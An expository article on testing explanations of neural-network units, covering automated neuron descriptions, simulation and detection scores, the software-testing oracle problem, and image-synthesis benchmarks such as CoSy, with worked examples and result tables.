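# Generated test cases as oracles for explanations of language model behaviour

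## Explanations, missing labels and test oracles

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside trained neural networks. They often state their findings in short, ordinary sentences. For example, they might say that one part of an image classifier responds to dogs' faces, or that one part of a language model responds to words about going back. A language model also produces such explanations of itself when a user asks why it gave a certain answer. Both kinds of explanation can be false, and usually nobody has a correct answer to compare them with. One way to test an explanation is to have a second model generate images or texts that fit it, then check whether the network under study reacts to them as it should if the explanation is true.

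### Units and features

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which computes one list of numbers from another. Each position in a list is a neuron, and the number there for a given input is the neuron's activation. A language model computes new activations for every token, which is a word or part of a word. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the broader term "unit" for any part of a network that gives a single number for an input, such as a single neuron or a weighted combination of neurons.

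Single neurons are hard to describe because most of them are polysemantic, meaning that they activate in several largely unrelated contexts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to produce units that are easier to interpret. An SAE is a second network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reproduce the first network's activations while keeping nearly all of its own hidden neurons at zero. Each hidden neuron, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in the original activations, and researchers hope that it represents only one thing. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) worked with SAEs in which fewer than 60 features are active at once, out of 131,000 in one of the larger cases. A single layer can therefore yield too many features for people to describe by hand, so language models now write most of the descriptions.

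### How a language model writes a description

Most later work follows a procedure from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with a number for each token's activation, and GPT-4 returned a short description. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

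Paulo and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAE features. They collected activations over ten million tokens of text and gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 short excerpts per feature with the active tokens marked. One feature was active in phrases such as "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The model's description was prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or a reversal. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 for a million features.

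The choice of excerpts affects the description. When Paulo and colleagues showed only the strongest examples, the descriptions were concise and specific but missed much of what the feature responds to at lower strength. When they sampled evenly across the range of activation, some descriptions became too broad to mean anything. One feature can therefore get two different descriptions, each a fair summary of the examples used. More recent systems revise their initial descriptions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes hypotheses about features of Gemma-2-2B, then tests, refines and ranks them.

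### Why there is nothing to compare with

A correct answer does exist for the output neurons of an image classifier. Each one corresponds to a class, and the class name is its label. Neuron 504 in the output layer of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, is the "coffee mug" neuron because its designers trained it to be. An explanation method that calls it "mug" has done well. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, point out that this comparison works only for output neurons. Hidden neurons develop their roles during training without anyone assigning them, so they have no labels to compare an explanation with.

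People can supply the labels. The largest attempt is MILANNOTATIONS, a dataset that Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. For each of about 20,000 units in seven vision models, they took the 15 images that activated the unit most and highlighted the regions responsible. Three crowd workers per unit then each described what the regions had in common. The team used the resulting 60,000 or so labels to train its own description method, MILAN.

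Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, checked whether these labels could serve as ground truth. They chose 103 hidden neurons of the classifier ResNet-152 on which at least two of the three workers roughly agreed. They then compared the workers' labels with those from MILAN, their own method Describe-and-Dissect, and CLIP-Dissect, which picks a label from a fixed list. As a baseline, they gave every neuron the same label, "depictions". The table shows the average similarity in meaning to the workers' labels on three standard measures, where higher is better. The last row compares the workers' labels with one another.

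| Source of the label | CLIP cosine | mpnet cosine | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| Workers compared with one another | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

The empty label beat every real method on all three averages, though in the deepest of the four layers Describe-and-Dissect narrowly beat it on two measures, once by 0.0005. On the mpnet measure, "depictions" was about twice as close to the workers' labels as those labels were to one another. Bai and colleagues blame noise and disagreement among the workers and conclude that the dataset cannot be used to rank methods. The similarity measures are probably also partly at fault, since a vague word scores as fairly similar to everything. The comparison would still fail,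 because using the labels this way requires some similarity measure.

Better annotators might not solve the problem either. Kopf and colleagues object that people who see only the images that most activate a neuron describe those images, which may not represent its behaviour the rest of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that many real neurons have a single correct description, because some are polysemantic and others respond to graphical patterns that have no name. Another option is to invent neurons whose role is known in advance. Bills's team handcrafted a set of these "neuron puzzles". Lee and colleagues used them to compare ways of prompting the describing model, but there were only 19 puzzles and the differences were of borderline statistical significance.

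### The oracle problem in software testing

Software engineers have faced a similar difficulty for decades. To test a program, they need an input and a way to tell whether the output is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. Inputs are easy to generate automatically, but oracles are much harder to automate. Some programs seem to have no oracle at all, because people wrote them to find out the answer in the first place.

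Suppose a program that should compute the exponential function e^x returns 1.3499 for x = 0.3. A tester with no other source for that value cannot tell whether it is correct, but does know that e^a × e^(−a) is always 1. So the tester runs the program on −0.3 and multiplies the two outputs. If the second output is 0.7508, the product is about 1.0135, and the program has a bug, although the tester still does not know the right value for either input.

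This is metamorphic testing, which dates from a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen and colleagues. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. The expected relation between the outputs need not be an equation. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a search engine, where adding a word to a query should never increase the number of results. On Google, "metamorphic" gave about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" gave 8,380, so the engine passed.

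A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A program that returns 1 for every input passes the multiplication check, and so does one that computes powers of 2 instead of powers of e. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts everything correct and sound if everything it accepts is correct. The multiplication check is complete, apart from rounding errors, but far from sound.

Another workaround is the pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program written by a separate team. The tester runs both versions on the same inputs, and if their outputs differ, at least one version is wrong.

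### Simulation on existing text

The main automatic score for descriptions of language model units works much like a pseudo-oracle. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a neuron, with no other information about it, and asked for the neuron's activation on each token of excerpts that had not been used to write the description. For the movie neuron above, GPT-4 should predict a high number on "film" and roughly zero on "the". The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

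Scores were mostly low. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the same title that just over 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more, about a third of one per cent of the total. Lee and colleagues, who used a cheaper model as the simulator, got an average of about 0.12 for GPT-4's descriptions of randomly chosen neurons. But a low score is hard to interpret, because the description may be bad, the neuron may have no short description, or the simulator may be too weak to apply a good description.

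The choice of text matters here too. Most units are inactive most of the time, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note in *Automated Interpretability*, so a random sample may contain almost no activations to predict. Researchers usually mix random excerpts with the most activating ones. Paulo and colleagues accept that this saves money but say it introduces bias. Simulation is still expensive, and according to *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), it needs fairly large models to give meaningful results. Detection, one of Paulo and colleagues' cheaper alternatives, only asks a model whether a whole passage activates the feature.

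Detection treats a description as a way of sorting inputs into two piles, and two quantities describe how well it sorts. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that do activate the unit. Recall is the share of inputs activating the unit that do fit the description. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate them with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit activates on pets, that is, on the dogs and the cat. The description "animal" fits all six pictures and only three activate the unit, so precision is 0.5, while recall is a perfect 1. The description "dog" has a precision of 1, but it covers only two of the three activating pictures, so recall is 0.67. "Pet" scores 1 on both. EleutherAI, a research group, gives an example from text, a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Describing it as "stop" loses precision, and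 describing it as "stop" after "don't" loses recall. (Some papers swap the two names, because they treat the unit as a classifier for the concept.)

### From the explanation to new inputs

Simulation and detection both start from existing text and test whether the description accounts for the activations on it. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on unfamiliar text, since it may only describe a correlation. Another approach is to start from the description and generate text to test it. For example, if a feature is described as responding to "stop" after "won't", a language model can write any number of sentences containing "won't stop" on subjects absent from the original excerpts. If the description is correct, the feature should activate on all of them.

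Kopf and colleagues do this for image models. They use the description as a prompt for a text-to-image model, then compare the unit's activations on the generated pictures with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. Pictures that fit the description should activate the unit more than pictures that do not. As in metamorphic testing, this relation between inputs can be checked without knowing the right activation for any one picture.

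One of their scores for this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, which is the share of all test-control pairs in which the test input has the higher activation. For example, if two test pictures give activations of 0.3 and 0.9, and three controls give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, there are six pairs. The first test picture's activation is higher than two of the controls' and the second's is higher than all three, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUC does not establish recall, because the generated pictures all come from the description. Anything else that activates the unit can appear only among the controls, where it lowers the score slightly or goes unnoticed.

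## The argument for using generated inputs as ground truth

Generated inputs are most useful when the concept in an explanation is rare. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", and an explanation that says it activates on the years 2000 and 2001. The usual simulation test uses the five excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly and five random ones, so it exposes the mistake only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the explanation will get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. A tester who writes sentences from the explanation would put "2001" in about half of them and see the mistake.

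### From an explanation to a score

Huang and colleagues treat an explanation as the set of all strings that fit it. The set for "years between 2000 and 2003" contains four numerals, but also "the year before 2002" and too many other phrases to test in full, so a generator supplies a sample. In their experiments, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases for each explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. The tester then computes a score from the unit's activations on the sample, such as the AUC or the simpler hit rate, which is the share of generated inputs that activate the unit.

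The procedure has changed little since. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) adapts the image test of Kopf and colleagues to text, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) still scores a description by generating examples from it and measuring the activations they produce.

The measurements concern particular inputs, but the tester wants to draw a conclusion about the explanation. That step needs five premises:

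- The inputs express what the prompt says.
- They cover the range of the concept, and not just its most typical cases.
- The controls lack the concept.
- The unit reacts to the concept, and not to some trace of the input's artificial origin.
- The tests are independent of whoever wrote the explanation.

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that a concept is either present in a text or absent, that it is rare in natural text, and that a feature encoding it activates much more strongly when it is present. They concede that these assumptions will not always hold.

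A good explanation can fail when the generated inputs do not express the prompt. Text-to-image models have difficulty with abstract descriptions such as "similar patterns", and GPT-3.5's sentences were wrong mostly for explanations about spelling, because the model does not receive individual letters as input. The prompt itself can also be unclear. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", and "pizza and related food items" could include all Italian food or only pizza toppings.

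A bad explanation can pass if the generated inputs cover a concept poorly. If a generator given the prompt "dog" draws only golden retrievers, a unit that responds only to golden retrievers will seem to respond to dogs in general. Samples are also small, typically 5 to 20 inputs per description, according to Puri and colleagues.

Controls that contain the concept lower a good explanation's score. One could ask a model to write controls without the concept, but Puri and colleagues prefer random natural text because a model told to avoid something may write oddly.

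The artificial origin of generated inputs matters most when the controls are natural. A feature that responds to the style of machine-written prose would activate on every generated sentence, so almost any description of it would score well against human-written controls. This worry is realistic for text, because *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAE features to detect AI-written text, which can only work if some features respond differently to it. For images, Kopf and colleagues found that the output neurons of four classifiers reacted only slightly more strongly to synthetic pictures than to photographs of the same class.

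Independence is getting harder to maintain because the systems that write explanations now generate inputs too. *LINE* (2026) generates concept images while searching for a description, much as Kopf and colleagues do when scoring one. In *From Input to Output* by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), one model proposes a description, does the main scoring, and revises the description for up to ten rounds based on the scores. If the generator produces unusual examples of submarines, a description fitted to what is unusual about them will pass.

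### Assumed labels and measured responses

"Ground truth" can mean two things here. One is the label that the tester assumes from the prompt, so a picture counts as a submarine because the tester asked for one. The other is the unit's measured activation for that picture.

Barr and colleagues define ground truth as a conceptual oracle that always gives the right answer, and say that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. An assumed label is a guess at that oracle's answer about the picture's content, while a measured response involves no such guess because it comes from running the network.

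Suppose the generator draws a whale instead of a submarine, and the unit's activation is 0.1. The assumed label is wrong, but 0.1 is still exactly what the unit outputs for that picture. A tester who trusts the label will conclude that the unit misses some submarines, while one who looks at the picture will see that 0.1 is the unit's response to a whale.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that one can score an explanation by treating the activation as the truth and the explanation as a prediction of it, or by treating the concept label as the truth and the unit as a classifier. They call the choice arbitrary. The score can be computed either way, but only the second requires trusting the generator, because the labels of generated inputs are assumed.

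### What a hit rate hides

Suppose a tester generates 100 pictures of submarines and the unit activates on 60 of them. Let v be the share of pictures that are valid, meaning that they really show a submarine, and let s be the share of valid pictures that activate the unit. If the unit never activates on invalid pictures, the hit rate is v × s. Two very different situations then give the same result (counts are rounded):

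| Situation | v | s | Valid, unit active | Valid, unit inactive | Invalid | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good pictures, poor fit between unit and explanation | 0.95 | 0.63 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Poor pictures, perfect fit | 0.60 | 1.00 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 |

When a generated test fails, the tester should doubt the explanation or the unit if the pictures are good. Otherwise, the tester should keep the explanation and replace the generator. A generated test can reject something correct, unlike the multiplication check on the exponential program.

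An independent estimate of v distinguishes the two situations. Someone who cannot see the activations counts the valid pictures, and dividing the hit rate by this estimate gives s. Checking only the 40 pictures that did not activate the unit takes less work. About 35 of them are valid if the fit is poor, and none if the fit is perfect.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) checked misses in this way in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had GPT-4.1-mini write new texts resembling a feature's activating examples, without using a description of the feature. Annotators then judged 62 texts that had failed to activate the feature they were written for, mixed blind with real activating examples and texts written for other features. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. So for these features, which all had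 high interpretability scores, most misses were not caused by badly generated texts. Huang and colleagues instead checked their sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the bad ones before scoring. Their average precision of 0.64 therefore estimates s, not v × s.

Here v is the share of generated inputs that are valid, and s is the share of valid inputs that activate the unit. Dividing the hit rate by v gives s only if invalid inputs never activate the unit. If a share f of them do, the hit rate is v × s + (1 − v) × f. With v = 0.60, s = 0.80 and f = 0.30, the hit rate is 0.60, and dividing by v gives 1.00 instead of 0.80. It is better to label each input as valid or invalid and count the hits in each group.

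### Why a pass is one-sided

"This unit responds to submarines" normally means that submarines activate the unit and other things do not. Generated text about submarines cannot show whether other things activate it, and random controls are a poor test of this when concepts are rare.

Suppose a unit responds equally to submarines and coffee mugs and to nothing else, and the controls are photographs drawn equally from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image dataset that includes both objects. If the description is "submarine", each generated picture activates the unit more strongly than all the photographs from the 998 classes that leave it inactive and, on average, half of those from the other two. The AUC is therefore 0.999. The correct description, "submarine or coffee mug", gets the same AUC, so the test cannot distinguish a complete description from one that misses half of what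 the unit does. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude more generally that labels taken from prompts favour descriptions that are too specific.

To test whether *only* submarines activate the unit, one has to start from the unit's activations. Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus for tokens that activated each neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the explanation. Liu and colleagues use generated text but also ask for near misses, inputs close to the concept that should not activate the feature. A description passes if at least 80% of the intended inputs activate the feature and at least 80% of the near misses do not. This should catch a description that is a little too narrow. It would probably not reveal that coffee mugs also activate the unit, because a model given only the word "submarine" is unlikely to generate text about them.

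### Other sources of labels

The alternative to assuming labels is to take existing inputs and have somebody or something label them.

Human raters are expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three crowd workers check every image in ImageNet's validation set against a single explanation would cost about $600. They reduced this to $0.72 by showing two workers 90 images and combining the answers with Bayes' rule. They chose mostly images where the neuron was active and a cheap model detected the concept.

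Workers also make mistakes, about 13% of the time even for clear concepts such as "lizard". This is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images show the concept, one worker would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The same error rate does much less harm when workers check generated pictures, because so many of them are valid. In the submarine example, workers would estimate v at about 0.83 instead of 0.95, or 0.57 instead of 0.60, so the two situations would still be easy to tell apart.

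Experts may know more, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that their explanations of model components can be subjective or incomplete.

Labelled datasets can be reused without further labelling, but they can only test explanations that match their categories. In the crowdsourcing study, methods limited to the labels of Broden, an image dataset with pixel-level annotations, did relatively poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because Broden lacks concepts such as animal species.

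Having a model label existing inputs is cheap and works for any concept. On average, the same two explanation methods ranked first and second whether the labels came from crowd workers or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The top method had learned its explanations from SigLIP's labels, which may have helped it, but it also ranked first when the labels came from the workers' ratings without SigLIP's estimates. For text, the labels can depend heavily on which model is used. Puri and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o labelled as free of a concept, but on only 45% of those it labelled as partially expressing the concept. If a concept is rare, even a 7% error rate on texts without it would produce more false positives than there are true examples.

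Existing text can also reveal the answer. In a test called fuzzing, a model sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most activating passages had their strongest activation on the centre token because the pipeline had cropped them that way. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked, without using the explanation, averaged 97.9% accuracy across activating and non-activating passages, against 83.8% for the language models. Chen found no sign that the models used this shortcut, but only 16 items per model could have revealed it. Generated sentences avoid this problem because the generator writes them before anyone has measured where the unit activates.

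Labels assumed from prompts need no rater and no search through a corpus. Liu and colleagues note that such searches are efficient across many features but inefficient for a few. However, generated inputs can be invalid, and controls may contain the concept without anyone having labelled it. In their earlier paper on evaluation methods, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating precision from generated inputs and recall from human labels of the inputs that most activate the unit. This limits the amount of labelling because recall depends only on inputs that activate the unit.

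## Images synthesised from a neuron's label

Kopf and colleagues call their image test CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis. They first tried it on neurons whose role they knew, and later work has reused and adapted it.

### The procedure

A tester needs a neuron, a label for it, a text-to-image model and a set of ordinary photographs. Take neuron 504 of ResNet18, the output neuron for "coffee mug". The tester turns the label into a prompt, "realistic photo of a close up of coffee mug", and has Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an openly available text-to-image model, draw 50 pictures. ResNet18 then processes these pictures and a set of controls, such as the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, and the tester records neuron 504's activation on each. (Some neurons output a grid of numbers, one per image region. CoSy uses the average.)

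The last step compares the two lists. If the controls give activations a₁ to aₙ, with mean ā, and the synthetic pictures give b₁ to bₘ, with mean b̄, the AUC defined earlier and the mean activation difference (MAD) are:

AUC = (number of pairs in which aᵢ < bⱼ) / (n × m)

MAD = (b̄ − ā) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the control activations. Suppose, as in the earlier AUC example, that two test pictures give 0.3 and 0.9 and three controls give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The means are 0.6 and 0.23, and s is 0.15, so the MAD is 2.4, meaning that the test pictures activate the neuron on average 2.4 standard deviations more than the controls do. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, while MAD also depends on their size. If the second test picture gave 9 instead of 0.9, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the MAD would be about 29.

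For a hidden neuron the steps are the same, except that the label comes from an explanation method. Kopf and colleagues illustrate this with neuron 80 in the layer just before ResNet18's output. They generated 50 images for each method's label and compared each set with the same controls. Generating the images for three labels took about 12 minutes on three GPUs.

### Checks on neurons with known labels

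Kopf and colleagues first checked how closely the generated pictures resembled real photographs. They chose 50 ImageNet classes at random and used two generators, SDXL and Stable Cascade, to make 50 pictures of each class from each of five prompts. They then measured the cosine similarity (at most 1) between the CLIP embeddings of these pictures and those of real photographs of the same class. They did the same for Places365, a dataset of scenes.

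| Prompt | ImageNet, SDXL | ImageNet, Stable Cascade | Places365, SDXL | Places365, Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| "a painting of [concept]" | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| "photo of [concept]" | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| "realistic photo of [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

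Only the painting prompt is clearly worse. The other differences are much smaller than the standard deviations of 0.08 or 0.09. The team chose SDXL, with the close-up prompt for objects and "photo of" for scenes. It is hard to say whether 0.72 is high, because the tables do not include the same measure for pairs of real photographs.

The pictures' similarity to one another is more worrying, because a test should cover the whole range of a concept and similar pictures miss some of it. For SDXL on ImageNet, similarity is 0.84 with "photo of" and 0.89 with the close-up prompt, so the close-up prompt, which best matches real photographs, also produces the least variety. Stable Cascade's pictures are even more alike, at 0.92 to 0.94.

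In the second check, classifiers reacted only slightly more strongly to synthetic pictures than to real ones. The team computed the MAD for 50 output neurons in each of four classifiers, using real photographs of each neuron's own class as the controls, so a MAD of 0 would mean no difference. For all four classifiers, 0 lay within one standard deviation. Neuron 504's responses to synthetic and real mugs overlapped a lot. One likely reason for the stronger response to synthetic pictures is that a mug in close-up is easier to recognise than one in the background of a kitchen.

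The third check is the most important because it tests the scores. The team again took 50 output neurons per classifier and scored each one twice, first with pictures of its own class and then with pictures of a randomly chosen class. Depending on the classifier, the average AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 for true labels and 0.44 to 0.49 for random labels. The average MAD was 6.5 to 13.1 for true labels and −0.2 to 0.1 for random ones.

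The controls in this check included real photographs of the neuron's own class. Removing them left the AUC of true labels unchanged to two decimals but raised their MAD, from 13.1 to 14.7 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. These 50 photographs out of 50,000 account for only 0.1% of the pairs, so including them can lower the AUC by at most 0.001. But the neuron's activations on them are so extreme that they increase the standard deviation of the controls by about 10%, which lowers the MAD.

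The random seed also made little difference. Across six classes with ten seeds each, the average AUC was 0.998, and the lowest class average was 0.992, for "beer bottle".

### From output neurons to hidden ones

The checks show that classifiers can recognise the synthetic pictures and that randomly chosen labels do no better than guessing on average. But output neurons are the easy case, because their labels name things like coffee mugs, which are common and have a standard appearance. A hidden neuron's label may be a phrase that nobody would use to caption a photograph. All the true labels in the check were class names, so the results don't show what score a correct label gets when the generator cannot draw it.

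The wrong labels were also easy to rule out, because they were random classes. "Coffee mug" is much easier to distinguish from "submarine" than from "cup", but a reasonable explanation method is more likely to give "cup" as the wrong label. Even random labels sometimes score well. For ResNet18, their AUC averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so if the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one random label in seven scores above 0.7. I would therefore trust an average over 50 neurons much more than the score of any one of them.

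### The benchmark

Kopf and colleagues then scored three explanation methods, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, on 50 random hidden neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. MILAN generates free text. In this test, CLIP-Dissect chose from the 20,000 most common English words plus the dataset's class names. INVERT, which Kopf and two co-authors had earlier helped to develop, picks the class name for which the neuron has the highest AUC on real, labelled photographs.

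The table gives the average AUC, followed by the average MAD.

| Network (training data) | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
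| DenseNet161 (Places365) | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

MILAN comes last on every network and is sometimes no better than guessing. Of the other two, INVERT has the higher AUC on four networks and CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD on five. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that INVERT may have an advantage on AUC because it chooses its labels by AUC. Its labels are also all class names, which SDXL draws well.

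A second team reran the CoSy benchmark in *LINE*, scoring CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on 100 neurons per network. On the four networks that both studies used, INVERT's AUC was 0.08 to 0.10 lower than in the original and CLIP-Dissect's was 0.03 to 0.08 lower. CLIP-Dissect now scored higher than INVERT on ResNet18 and on the Places365 version of ResNet50. The differences could come from the samples of neurons or the settings for the two methods, but probably not from the image generator, since both studies used SDXL. The benchmark does not show which method is better.

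### Lower layers

Kopf and colleagues also compared the methods on ResNet18, using 50 neurons from each of layers 1 to 4 and the output layer. Every method scored lower in layers closer to the input. The drop was clearer in MAD than in AUC, which stayed high for INVERT and CLIP-Dissect. They added a fourth method, FALCON, which matches captions to cropped regions of the images that most activate a neuron. FALCON scored about 0.5, but the team had switched off the filter that limits it to neurons it can explain, because the filter would have left only 27 neurons in three layers. On those 27, FALCON still did worse than INVERT and CLIP-Dissect.

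One explanation for the low scores is that the labels really are worse. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to simple patterns, but in the team's examples from layer 2, the methods mostly gave them complicated labels.

Human ratings in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), however, indicated that neurons in very early and very late layers were the most explainable. Three raters per neuron judged how well that method's labels matched the ten most activating photographs, for up to 200 neurons in each of five layers. A colour word may be easy to confirm in photographs but still make a poor prompt for a close-up. Alternatively, the raters may have been lenient because they saw only the most activating images. The two studies measure different things, so their results do not show which explanation is correct.

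### Labels that are hard to draw

MILAN's labels include "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns". Kopf and colleagues think SDXL's difficulty in drawing these probably contributed a lot to MILAN's low scores. If so, the benchmark partly measures how well SDXL can draw a label.

The controls may also lower the AUC. White areas are common in photographs. If 40% of the controls contained them and activated the neuron as strongly as the test pictures do, a correct label would get an AUC of about 0.80 even with a perfect image generator, because the test picture would produce the higher activation in only half of the comparisons with those controls.

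Kopf and colleagues reply that explanations should be understandable to humans, so if a label is hard to turn into images, the label is partly at fault. This is convincing for "nothing" and "similar patterns", which give a reader almost no idea of which images will activate the neuron. It is less convincing for "white areas", because anyone could sort photographs by that description and a neuron might respond to it.

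Image generators cannot draw what some precise labels describe. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) labelled units of a skin-cancer model with phrases such as "longitudinal nail streaks", a label that would be clear to a dermatologist. They had no image generator for such images, so they could score the labels only on real ones. Whether a generator can draw something depends largely on its training data, which has little to do with how well the label describes the neuron.

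MILAN's labels can also be tested on real photographs, without a generator. Before their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues screened eight methods that give each neuron a simple label. They used SigLIP to estimate how well each photograph fitted the label, then correlated these estimates with the neuron's activations. For the last hidden layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.187 for INVERT and 0.092 for MILAN, the lowest of the eight. MILAN also came last on a vision transformer, with 0.019. However, it was designed for neurons that output a grid of activations, and the neurons tested there output single numbers.

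SigLIP might also be bad at judging phrases like "white areas", so human judgments are a useful second test. Bai and colleagues had crowd workers rate on a five-point scale how well labels matched real images. MILAN's labels averaged below 3.3 on both networks tested, while CLIP-Dissect's averaged 3.67 and 3.52.

MILAN therefore seems to deserve its low rank, but not its near-random scores. On ResNet50, CoSy gave it an AUC of 0.44 and a slightly negative MAD, as if its labels carried no information. But on real photographs its labels had about half the correlation of its rivals' labels, and people rated them only moderately lower. Most likely, MILAN's labels are worse and CoSy exaggerates the difference. Both comparisons on real images, however, involved Oikarinen and Weng, who also developed CLIP-Dissect.

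So the reply is a better defence of the ranking than of the scores. Someone who wants to penalise vague labels could have people rate the labels' clarity separately, and estimate the share of valid pictures. In *LINE*, the generator failed to draw "weighted axis". Such failures are easy to spot with a quick look at the pictures, which the method keeps alongside the labels.

### Scoring a label against others on a list

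Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, adapted CoSy to evaluate their own labelling method. SemanticLens crops a neuron's most activating images to the relevant regions, averages their embeddings from a CLIP-like model, and picks the label from a list whose text embedding is closest. To score the result, the team had Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, draw 40 pictures for every label on the list. They used no control photographs. If a(k) is the neuron's average activation on the pictures for label k, the score of that label is:

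φ(k) = (a(k) − lowest a) / (highest a − lowest a)

The lowest and highest values come from the whole list. For example, if the list is "dog", "mug" and "car", with average activations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the three labels score 1, 0.5 and 0.

Every picture is synthetic, so if a neuron reacts equally to the style of all generated images, the extra activation cancels out and does not raise the score. But a score of 1 means only that no other label on the list did better, so the best label gets 1 even if no label on the list fits the neuron well.

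The team tested the first 200 neurons in the final feature layer of five ImageNet classifiers, using three lists of labels. INVERT scored highest on four of the five classifiers when the list was ImageNet's 1,000 class names. CLIP-Dissect scored highest on all five with 1,344 labels from Broden, and SemanticLens on four with 531 labels from Paco, a dataset of object parts and attributes. On ResNet50v2, for example, INVERT scored 0.80 with the ImageNet names but 0.28 with the Paco labels. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that cropping helps SemanticLens with small parts of objects.

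The normalised score is misleading in early layers. Random labels scored between 0.06 and 0.13 in the last block of ResNet50v2, but about 0.5 in the first two blocks. A random label's score depends on how the labels' activations are spread between the lowest and the highest. It is near 0 if one label activates the neuron strongly and the rest hardly at all, and about 0.5 on average if the activations are spread evenly. Dreyer and colleagues call the early-layer scores artificially high and attribute them to the small gap between the highest and lowest activations. A small gap alone cannot be the reason, because the formula stretches any gap to run from 0 to 1.

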